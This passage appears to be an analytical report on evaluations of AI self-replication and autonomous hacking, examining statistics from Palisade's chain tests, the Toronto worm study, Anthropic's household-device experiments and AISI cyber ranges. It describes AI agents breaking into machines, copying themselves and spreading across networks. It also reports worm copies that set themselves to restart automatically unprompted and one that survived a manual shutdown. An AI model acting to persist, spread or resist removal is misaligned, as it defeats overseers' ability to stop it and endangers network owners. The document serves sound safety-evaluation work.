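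The success rate excluding runs where the agent refused measures capability, or how often the agent succeeds when it goes along with the instruction. METR (2024) advises that a model in a capability test should make a reasonable attempt at the goal, and a model that refuses has not made one. The rate over all runs measures how often someone who gave these instructions to the model, as its developer released it, would have got a working copy.

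A success rate that includes refused runs depends heavily on the instructions. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of first-hop runs, none of the second-hop runs and 78 percent of the third-hop runs. Air and colleagues attribute the high third-hop figure to an incidental detail of the prompt. The model's third-hop success rate is 6 percent excluding refused runs and 1 percent including them. Adding more prompts that the model tends to refuse could lower the second figure further.

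Leaving refusals out can also skew the rate. The researchers used many prompt wordings, and the remaining runs come disproportionately from those the model accepted. If the model performs better or worse with those wordings, the rate will be too high or too low for the whole set. Air and colleagues have published their transcripts, so someone could check this.

For deliberate misuse, whether the rate should include refusals depends on the model. A refusal takes little of an attacker's time, since the agent can stop at once, whereas a failed installation may take most of an hour. GPT-5.4 needed about seven runs for each success, but nearly four of those seven were refusals. An attacker with an open-weight model such as Qwen can try again or train the refusals away, so the rate without refusals is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it. With a closed model, the developer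 may notice the repeated requests and close the account, so refusals are part of the defence and the rate should include them.

Readers can easily miss which rate they are looking at. Min reported that Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19 percent "of attempts", but the model succeeded in only 7 percent of all its attempts. The paper's abstract also uses the phrase "of attempts". The choice of rate also affects forecasts. With an attempt every 45 minutes, a rate of 73 percent gives about 6,000 copies in 12 hours, rather than the 13,000 that The Decoder reported from Palisade's simulator. For GPT-5.4, the total falls from about 100 copies to nine. These lower totals are probably underestimates, because they are calculated as if a refusal took as long as a full attempt.

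### Where to draw the success line

Air and colleagues required the new copy to answer a request. Their milestone counts show what an easier requirement would have given:

| Measure | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the weights onto the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the inference server | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answered (the published rule) | 6% | 16% | 81% |
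| Average share of the eight milestones reached | 67% | 84% | 95% |

All four rows describe the same runs, without refusals. Depending on the row, the big improvement came with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The choice of row can also reverse a ranking. Opus 4.5 started a server in 70 percent of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in only 33 percent. But every server Qwen started gave an answer, so under the published rule its success rate was twice that of Opus 4.5.

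Counting only finished runs as successes can make steady progress look sudden, because small errors compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes 12 percent of runs. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that a slight drop in an agent's error rate can look like a sudden new ability.

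This explains only part of the jump to 81 percent. Once the server had started, the copy answered in 6 of 26 runs with Opus 4.5 and in 29 of 34 with Opus 4.6, so the last step also improved abruptly. If Opus 4.6 had only matched Opus 4.5 on the earlier steps, it would still have succeeded in about 60 percent of runs.

One remedy is to report a partial score next to the strict one. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on long research tasks, calls complete success too coarse a measure for tasks this difficult and adds three partial measures. One of these is the average share of checkpoints that the agent fully completes. The last row of the table applies the same idea to Palisade's milestones, and the score then rises fairly evenly instead of jumping suddenly.

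Average milestone scores are useful for tracking progress but a poor guide to danger. GPT-5 reached 65 percent of the milestones on average without ever starting a server, because half of them concern the break-in, which it nearly always managed. A server that never answers is not a replica, so Air and colleagues were right to require an answer for their main claim. Forecasters also need the earlier milestones, because small models' end-to-end scores alone would have given little warning that these models might catch up. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's end-to-end replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

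Testers could also use a stricter rule that requires the copy to start attacking another machine. In one variant of the Palisade test, the agent that did the copying also had to launch the next attacker. Qwen3.5-122B produced a responding replica in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, about 6 percent each. The researchers call this close to the first-hop rates. Qwen3.5-122B's rate is a third of its first-hop rate, but two successes are too few to show that the true rates differ.

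### How much a few dozen runs can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. Testers calculate a 95 percent interval by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. For a small number of pass-or-fail runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which Air and colleagues used for the error bars in their main chart. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p̂ of n runs, the interval is:

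(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so p̂ is 0.333 and z²/n is 0.107. The numerator is 0.387 ± 0.163, and dividing it by 1.107 gives an interval of 20 to 50 percent.

The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, which goes badly wrong when that rate is near 0 or 1. If an agent never succeeds, the interval has zero width, wrongly implying that success is impossible. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for repeated agent runs for this reason. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. In simulations for *How to Run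 Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval gave the best combination of accuracy and narrowness on pass-or-fail data.

| Result | Familiar interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 0 of 47 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8% |
| Opus 4, 2 of 36 | −2% to 13% | 2% to 18% |
| GPT-5.4, 12 of 36 | 18% to 49% | 20% to 50% |
| Opus 4.6, 29 of 36 | 68% to 93% | 65% to 90% |

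When a model has no successes, the upper end of the Wilson interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/50.84 for GPT-5. GPT-5 might therefore succeed in as many as 8 percent of runs, so the data do not show that it was worse than Opus 4, whose rate was 6 percent.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie when refusals are excluded, but Qwen's true rate could then be anywhere from 22 to 47 percent, so the two models could be equally good or quite far apart. Qwen's rate is higher when refusals are counted, but the intervals of 17 to 40 percent for Qwen and 9 to 24 percent for GPT-5.4 still overlap, and the gap could be chance. The paper also states that Qwen3.5-122B, at 19 percent, exceeds Opus 4, but that difference could be chance too. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, whether or not refusals are counted.

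These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having few runs. They assume that every run had the same chance of success, but the wording varied. All the first-hop runs also attacked the same web application, so more runs would have made the rate for that application more precise without showing how the agent would do on another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty and notes that an average pass rate does not show how much success varies from task to task. UK AISI warns that ignoring how runs are nested within tasks can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

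Success rates in Palisade's data vary widely. Qwen3.5-122B obtained login details in 72 percent of first-hop runs, 95 percent of second-hop runs and 99 percent of third-hop runs, against different applications at each hop. Estimating the rate for web applications in general would require testing many applications, even if testers attacked each one only a few times.

### Success rates along a chain

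The second-hop rate for Qwen3.5-122B, 10 of 114 runs, is conditional because most later hops began from saved successful copies. It measures how often a working copy makes another, and leaves out the chains that would have ended at the first hop. The third-hop rate, 6 of 94, is conditional in the same way.

If the hops are independent, an agent would complete all three without a break about 0.1 percent of the time (19 percent × 9 percent × 6 percent), or in one chain out of 930. Counting refusals as failures at every hop lowers the estimate to about one in 11,000.

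The assumption that hops are independent is doubtful, because a real chain passes one prompt from copy to copy, so a good wording helps at every hop. If half the wordings never worked and the other half worked twice as often as the average, the chance of three successful hops in a row would be about 0.4 percent, four times the simple product, although each hop taken separately would have the same average rate. The saved copies may also be unrepresentative. The published first-hop runs yielded only nine working copies, so many of the 114 second-hop runs presumably shared a starting point, along with any quirk in how the first agent set it up.

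The agent took control in 64 percent of first-hop runs and about 95 percent of later ones. Among runs in which it had taken control, it produced a working copy in 30 percent at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 7 percent at the third. Air and colleagues write that the copies mostly retain the agent's capabilities, which holds for breaking in but not for producing a working copy afterwards. The later applications may have been easier to break into, but installing a model should be much the same job at each hop, so something about the copied set-ups, or about how the researchers ran the later hops, seems to have made further copying harder.

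Testers can use the same multiplication within a single run, by starting the agent at each milestone and combining the results. Højmark and colleagues tried this on ten tasks, with 100 samples for each milestone and 100 complete runs for comparison. When they required agents to pass every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, which is all that matters to a real attacker, the method underestimated the rate, and its intervals missed the true rate on seven tasks. They attributed this to agents finding routes that the milestones leave out. Some of Palisade's agents also found such a route. At the second hop, 107 runs gained administrator control but only 90 had logged in first, because the weakness in that application let agents skip the login.

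The product also assumes that one failure ends the chain, which suits a test better than a real attack, where a working copy usually keeps running after a failure and can try again. At Palisade's rates, Qwen3.5-122B would need on average about 5 attempts for the first hop, 11 for the second and 16 for the third, or 32 in all. If every failure sent it back to the beginning, it would need more than 1,000 attempts. The estimate of 32 assumes that failed attempts go unnoticed and do not damage the target.

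The effect of retries is just as large when an agent never succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a four-milestone task from Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten unaided runs from the start of each milestone. From these 40 failures, the paper calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent. At 97.5 percent confidence, the limit is 185 attempts if every failure erases all progress, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A self-copying agent is closer to the second case, because each working copy preserves the progress made so far. Both figures assume that an agent starting from a prepared state does at least as well as one that got there by itself, which the tests did not check.

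Palisade's four-country chain shows that Qwen3.6-27B can complete three hops without a break. To estimate how often it would do so, we need to know how many chains the researchers started. Air and colleagues write that they launched the agent once, but their paper gives no count of other chains they may have tried or abandoned. If this was the only attempt, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 21 to 100 percent. If nine others had failed, it would run from 2 to 40 percent.

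The model's other results don't settle the question. If Qwen3.6-27B had kept its first-hop success rate of 33 percent on every hop, it would have completed about one chain in 27, so success on the first try would have been lucky but plausible. The published counts for later hops cover only Qwen3.5-122B, and the researchers measured the 33 percent in containers that differed from the four rented machines. The LessWrong post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* raises a similar complaint about Pan and colleagues' 2024 paper, which also described a chain of copies without making clear how often the attempts succeeded.

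## Tests of spread across many machines

Each copy in Palisade's four-country chain attacked one machine, which the researchers had chosen for it. A worm on a real network would find many machines at once, have to choose among them, and be able to return to any it had failed to break into. Two studies from 2026 came closer to these conditions. Guan and colleagues released a worm on their network of 33 simulated machines in Toronto, and Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested whether an agent could spread across eight simulated household devices.

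### Seven days on the Toronto network

Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times behind their four layers of containment. Each run lasted seven days, with no human help after the start. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor, and did not train it further. They credit the worm's success to the purpose-built harness the model ran in.

| Stage | Machines (average of 15 runs) | Share of all 33 | Share of the stage before |
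|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% | 95% |
| Gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Started a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The paper's introduction gives the last two results as 73.8 and 61.8 percent of the network. The second figure is right, but the first should be 70 percent, which is 23.1 divided by all 33 machines. The 73.8 percent comes from dividing by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. This small error makes the worm appear to lose 12 percent of the network between taking control and copying itself, when it lost 8 percent.

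The average of 31.3 is also the least certain of the three. The worm recorded suspected weaknesses in each machine as free text, and the researchers had another language model judge whether the text matched the weakness they had planted. They could check the other two measures, administrator rights and running copies, directly on the machines.

The paper reports that the worm controlled an average of 23.1 ± 3.9 machines per run. If 3.9 is a standard deviation, 15 runs estimate the average to within about two machines. But every run used the same 33 machines, so more runs would not show how the worm would do on a different network.

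### What a week of retries added

Individual attempts to break into a machine succeeded 44 percent of the time, but the worm compromised 70 percent of the network because a copy could try a machine that another copy had failed to break into.

One of the three machines with recently published flaws shows the difference between the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that the worm gets into a machine within a week. The worm made 27 attempts on this machine across all the runs, and 13 succeeded, a rate of 48 percent. If the worm never got into the machine twice in the same run, it got in during 13 of 15 runs, or 87 percent.

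The worm made few retries, however. At a success rate of 44 percent, 23.1 successes take about 52 attempts, which is fewer than two per machine over seven days. Guan and colleagues also calculated a success rate for each machine and averaged these rates, so that machines with many failed attempts did not count more than others. The average was 52 percent for machines with specific, published flaws and 55 percent for those with general mistakes such as default passwords. With one attempt per machine, the worm would therefore have taken over roughly 17 or 18 machines, so retries added five or six.

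This is only an estimate, because the attempts were not independent. Some machines could be accessed only with a password stored on another machine, so an attempt that was hopeless on the first day could be easy by the fifth. This is realistic, because intruders on company networks often use stolen passwords to move between machines. It also means that a network's weakest machines can determine how far a worm spreads into the rest.

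If every attempt on every machine had had a 44 percent chance of success, four attempts would have been enough 90 percent of the time, but even with retries the worm failed to break into about ten machines in an average run. It did worst against web applications, Windows machines and machines that needed a stolen password, where its success rates ranged from 34 to 49 percent. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it found the right weakness and chose a suitable method but made mistakes in the code or commands. Such mistakes should become rarer as small models get better at programming, so the study probably understates what a newer model of the same size could do on this network.

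An average run included nearly 30 failed attempts. On a defended network, any of them might have alerted someone, a risk the test leaves out.

### A slow worm

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network. WannaCry, a conventional worm that spread in 2017, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. WannaCry repeated one fixed attack as fast as the network allowed, whereas the Toronto worm needed hundreds of answers from its model for every machine it attacked. The Toronto worm's advantage is that it has more than one method of entry, so closing a single flaw would not stop it.

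The number of infected machines also rose at a steady rate and then slowed, instead of doubling repeatedly as in Palisade's online simulator. It slowed because the worm ran out of machines that were easy to infect. The early growth may have been steady because new copies of the worm added no computing power. All the runs shared a pool of 30 processors, which gave each run about two, however many copies it contained. A worm that gained processors as it spread might have accelerated.

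As Guan and colleagues point out, an attacker might start with a single processor, so the pool was probably generous at the beginning of a run, though less so by the end. If the worm had taken over the five machines designated as having processors at the average rate of 70 percent, and installed its model on 69 percent of those it took, it would have had two or three processors of its own after a week.

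### Where the model ran

In these 15 runs, however, the worm never ran its model on a machine it had broken into. The copies sent their model requests back through earlier copies to the starting machine, which passed them to the shared pool. Switching off the starting machine would presumably have stopped them all. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point whose removal would halt it, but this describes how they designed it to work once it has its own processors, which the main experiments did not test.

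The agent succeeded in 69 percent of attempts in the separate installation test, where it started with administrator access, so it did not have to break in. In 30 of the 32 attempts, it at least got a copy of the worm running, because a copy without its own model could use the shared pool instead.

Breaking in, installing the model and using that model to attack the next machine each worked, but no run combined all three. Palisade's chain did combine them, though with a single target at each hop. The paper claims to have shown a "self-sustaining" threat, which is a reasonable inference from the two experiments together, but neither experiment demonstrates it.

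### A weakness on every machine, and nobody defending

The Toronto researchers planted a weakness on every machine and let the worm reach every machine from every other. They call this layout a worst case because many companies divide their networks so that an intruder on one machine cannot contact most of the rest. On at least one machine, they also supplied login details, so the worm only had to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's.

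A real network would have many machines with no usable weakness, and a worm would waste time on them. Suppose only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm could not tell which. If it still made about 52 attempts in a week, about five would be against vulnerable machines, and it would take over two or three of them. The true number would depend on how quickly the worm gave up on machines it could not break into, which cannot be measured on a test network where every machine is vulnerable.

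A similar qualification applies to the three machines with recently published flaws, where the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent). Its model had finished training before the flaws were disclosed, but for two of the machines the researchers had given it a document containing public instructions for the attack. The result shows that a small model can follow attack instructions it did not see in training, which is worrying because criminals can read the same instructions. It does not show that the model could work out an attack from only an announcement that a flaw exists.

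The targets had no active defences, so the test does not show how many attempts security software would block, how soon someone would notice the worm, or whether it could spread faster than staff could remove it. Palisade's researchers cite a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, so a worm might run for a week without interference. But this one did not try to hide, and it left consistent traces that ordinary network monitoring could pick up. The researchers warn that an attacker could build a stealthier worm, but they did not test one.

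They argue that these limits concern only the maturity of their prototype and don't affect the central finding. This is right if the finding is that a small model can carry an attack from one machine to another by reasoning about each one. But the limits do affect the 70 percent figure, which would almost certainly be much lower on a network with hardened machines and working defences.

### What happened when the researchers tried to stop it

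In one run, which the researchers excluded from their averages, they had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster than usual.

After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one. That copy still had working passwords and spread across the network again, so removing nearly all the others had achieved little. This happened by accident, but a company could face the same problem if a worm reached a machine that stores passwords for many others.

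In two other runs, the worm set a copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it, although it had not been instructed to do so. Guan and colleagues think the agent inferred this step from the general aim of keeping a copy working. The agent could therefore have become harder to remove without any wish to survive, although a defender would face the same difficulty either way.

### Anthropic's three experiments

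The Toronto worm's model needs a processor that few people own. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI worm could run on cheap household devices instead. Their post reports three main experiments, which news coverage tended to blend. None of them included everything a self-spreading model would have to do.

| Experiment | Machines | What did the installing | Model installed | Result |
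|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap devices | 15 real Android TV boxes | The researchers, by hand | Gemma4-26B | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware | Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on eight of the nine types |
| Spreading across a network | Eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, from a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

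In the first experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand TV boxes at about $55 each and divided Google's open model Gemma4-26B among them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). No AI agent took part in the installation. The experiment shows that hardware this cheap can run a fairly capable model, but only just, since the model wrote roughly one word every three or four seconds.

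At that speed, the boxes could write about 34,000 tokens a day. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of answers from its model for each machine it attacked. If a worm on TV boxes needed 300 answers of 200 tokens each, writing them would take nearly two days, and reading the computer's output would take longer still. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a population to take days to double.

量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the small Qwen model in the second experiment was installing Llama 3.1 8B rather than itself, and that Qwen's first-generation success rate at installation was 45 percent. Both this rate and the "eight of nine" result can be true if the latter counts the types of hardware on which the model succeeded at least once. On that reading, the model can work on a wide range of devices but fails more often than not on a first attempt,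 which matters less for a worm that can try again.

The spread experiment is the closest to the Toronto study. The researchers simulated the Android devices on eight cloud machines behind a firewall. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the other. The worm started on one of the eight, so a complete trial probably means seven new copies. With only five trials, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the rate of complete spread runs from 38 to 96 percent.

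### Why the spread result is an upper bound

Each simulated device had an open port, a point where it accepts network connections, that required no login, so an agent that found the device could connect to it. Requiring a password could only make the agent's task harder, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

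How far the real figure falls below the bound depends on the devices. Stanciuc notes that Kimwolf, a network of devices hijacked by criminals, grew to more than two million, most of them off-brand TV boxes. It is therefore plausible to assume that the worst devices on sale are easy to break into, but that assumption may be unrealistic for a well-made television or oven.

The bound also applies only to GLM-5.2 with the harness the researchers used. A stronger model might do better on the same eight devices, and might gain access on its own to devices that do require a login. The opening of the post says that stronger models can also complete the simplified task, so GLM-5.2 is the least capable system known to have passed.

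### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and heads the company CIQ, objected on X that the researchers had arranged the experiments to succeed. He argued that the experiments involved no hacking, that the models did not replicate themselves, and that the results showed no agency. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register.

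Kurtzer is right that the test didn't involve hacking, since the devices required no login. He is also right that it didn't show self-replication in the strict sense of a model copying itself, because GLM-5.2 was installing a different model, Llama.

His complaint about the set-up is only partly fair. The open port made access easy for every model but did not guarantee success. Most models failed, and GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. Like the Fudan experiments, the test measures whether a model can do the work that remains after access, but on many devices in turn. Whether an agent that does this work under instruction has "agency" depends partly on how the word is defined. The experiment did not test whether a model would begin to spread without being told to.

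The Dispute Index also lists the objection that the model controlling the spread, GLM-5.2, did not run on the simulated devices. Zhou and Freeman disclosed this themselves and explained that the devices were too small to run it. The objection is still the most damaging of the criticisms. The post warns that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off, but the experiment had one, the server running GLM-5.2. Without that server, the copies of Llama could have kept answering requests, but nothing in the results suggests that they could have continued the spread.

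In both studies, the machines that the worm took over did not supply the reasoning used to take over the next one. In the Toronto runs, this was because of a shortage of processors. Guan and colleagues did show separately that their worm could install the model it depends on. GLM-5.2 cannot yet be installed on a TV box, so the warning depends on smaller models becoming good enough to replace it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the post's own assessment: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

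Some outside reactions were hostile, but Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for when models cross a threshold of ability. The experiments are useful for this because they show which parts of the process already work and which still fail, and later tests can check whether the failing parts now work.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

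Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call the date a rough estimate. They write that replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after", but do not forecast them by the end of the year. The subheading of Stanciuc's article treats these two stages as one when it reports the researchers as saying that self-spreading AI could arrive this year.

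When the post appeared, the deadline was 80 days away. Progress that fast is possible because small improvements compound over a task with many steps, but the compounding also makes the date hard to predict. If small models are slightly worse at recovering from their own mistakes than their general ability suggests, they could miss the deadline by many months.

Palisade's results somewhat support the forecast. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Anthropic's 30-billion-parameter limit, had already broken into a target and copied itself in a third of its first-hop runs, and had completed a chain of three hops. It did this on data-centre processors, where installing a model is a familiar, well-documented task. The results don't show whether a model of that size can do the same on unusual, underpowered devices often enough to reach a whole group of them. Anyone with the same eight simulated devices could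 test this by running the newest small models through the same task.

Even a small model that passed the test would not be ready to spread through people's homes, because the model in control ran at server speed during the test. On TV boxes, a 26-billion-parameter model would need 15 boxes working together and would run very slowly. The researchers had all 15 boxes on one local network, and few households own that many. A copy divided among several homes would have to send its intermediate results over the internet, which would probably slow it further. The 9-billion-parameter model would need fewer boxes, but it is less capable.

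### Slow spread and removal

量子位 reports the researchers' calculation that a network the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. According to Stanciuc, their combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 H100s. The danger of such a worm would come more from how hard it would be to remove and what it could do on each home network than from its total computing power.

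Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 51 days if each doubling takes three days. This estimate assumes that the supply of vulnerable devices stays constant and nobody tries to remove the copies. Each new copy involves transferring several gigabytes, often between devices that normally never communicate. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect these transfers and quarantine the affected customers.

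Whether removal would be fast enough depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for diseases and which 量子位 says the researchers apply to worms. It is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If a copy survives for L days on average and produces a new one every D days, then:

R = L / D

The population tends to grow when R is above 1, but when R is below 1 the worm dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including the first. If a copy takes two days to make another and survives for one day, R is 0.5, and a single infection leads to an average of two copies. If copies survive for four days instead, R is 2 and the worm spreads.

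Neither study measured R, because nobody was removing copies in Anthropic's trials or in the Toronto runs that counted. But the formula shows why speed matters. A provider that cut off infected customers within a day could contain a worm that needed two days for each copy. It would be far too slow against a worm that copied itself in under an hour, as Palisade's agents did, if the worm could keep finding suitable machines.

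## How elicitation effort changes measured success

How fast a worm spreads depends partly on how often its attempts succeed, and the success rate that testers measure depends partly on how they run the agent. To isolate that effect, they have to give the same model the same task and change one thing, such as the token budget. Researchers have rarely done this in replication tests, so most of the evidence comes from hacking tests, where the agent breaks into machines but doesn't have to copy itself. The effects are probably in the same direction for replication, which is also a long task with many chances to go wrong, but their size may differ.

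### AISI's two cyber ranges

Much of this evidence comes from two cyber ranges built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. In Cooling Tower, the agent has to complete seven steps to attack an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

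AISI scores each run by the number of steps the agent completes, and reports separately how many runs reached the end. A count of steps makes an agent look closer to finishing than it is, because the later steps take longer. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run by any of the first seven models it tested completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. That is 69 percent of the steps, but a human expert would need about six hours for them and eight more for the other ten. (AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range from 14 hours to 20.)

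The same seven models did poorly on Cooling Tower, where the newest averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. This does not show that they were bad at attacking industrial equipment, because when an agent has to complete steps in order, getting stuck on one prevents the test from measuring its ability on later ones. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that AISI tested later, also failed to finish, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range.

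### What a larger token budget adds

The seven models came out between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for the oldest, GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59 percent. AISI points out that raising the budget takes no particular technical skill.

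Performance rose log-linearly with the budget, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps:

average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so b is about 6.2 steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, or 1.9 for each doubling.

| Token budget | Average steps by Opus 4.6 |
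|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 (measured) |
| 20 million | 11.7 (from the formula) |
| 40 million | 13.5 (from the formula) |
| 100 million | 16 (measured) |
| 1 billion | 22 (extrapolated) |

The first extra 10 million tokens add almost two steps, but once the budget reaches 100 million, adding two more takes another 100 million. If the gains kept shrinking this way, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so a 38-billion-token run would cost about $32,000. These figures are not a forecast, since a single step that the model cannot do would stop it whatever the budget. But they show why a better model can matter more than a bigger budget. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps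 with 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 would have needed about ten times as many tokens to match that.

Until late 2025, testers had less reason to worry about the budget, because most agents got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, each tested a set of models on their own private hacking tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes mainly from having many tasks and repeating each one.

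A low token limit reduces measured success most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent with a low limit can therefore finish the short tasks but runs out of tokens on the long ones. As of July 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have produced a success rate of zero for every model, including Mythos Preview.

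The token budget therefore also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to about 14. The time horizon also rose about 60 percent more steeply over the previous year with the larger budget, because newer models benefited more from the extra tokens.

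AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some purposes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but without it the newest models would succeed too often for anyone to calculate their time horizons. A small fixed budget is reasonable for comparing models over time, as long as nobody treats the result as the most a model can do.

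More tokens do not help on every kind of task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the budget that testers normally allow. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written. Replication gives an agent plenty of such feedback, because it can see whether a login worked and whether a copied model responds. Success rates in the replication tests so far may therefore have depended more on token and time limits than the published figures show.

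### Later versions and harder ranges

Different versions of a model can share the same name. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during development, which completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later checkpoint completed it in six of ten. AISI takes this as a reminder that ability can rise noticeably between releases.

The increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 11 to 60 percent for the first checkpoint and 31 to 83 percent for the second, and two equally good checkpoints would often differ this much by chance. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence. Neither result measures the effect of elicitation, because the testers were running a different version of the model. But a reader who didn't know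 this could easily have credited the improvement to better prompts or a better harness.

By late 2026 the first two ranges were too easy for the best models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have cut short at least half of its 12 successful runs.

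AISI warns that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve these results. The success rate was already 100 percent, so these changes could only reduce time or cost, or improve results on a harder network. Some features of the test made it easier. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well on simulated machines. Zorz also notes that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack.

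The gap between two models also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were as far apart as possible on Zero Energy. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes many shorter tasks, they scored 94 and 100 percent on simulated network attacks, and 51 and 52 percent on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The short tasks alone would have given little reason to expect the result on Zero Energy.

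### Ranges that fight back

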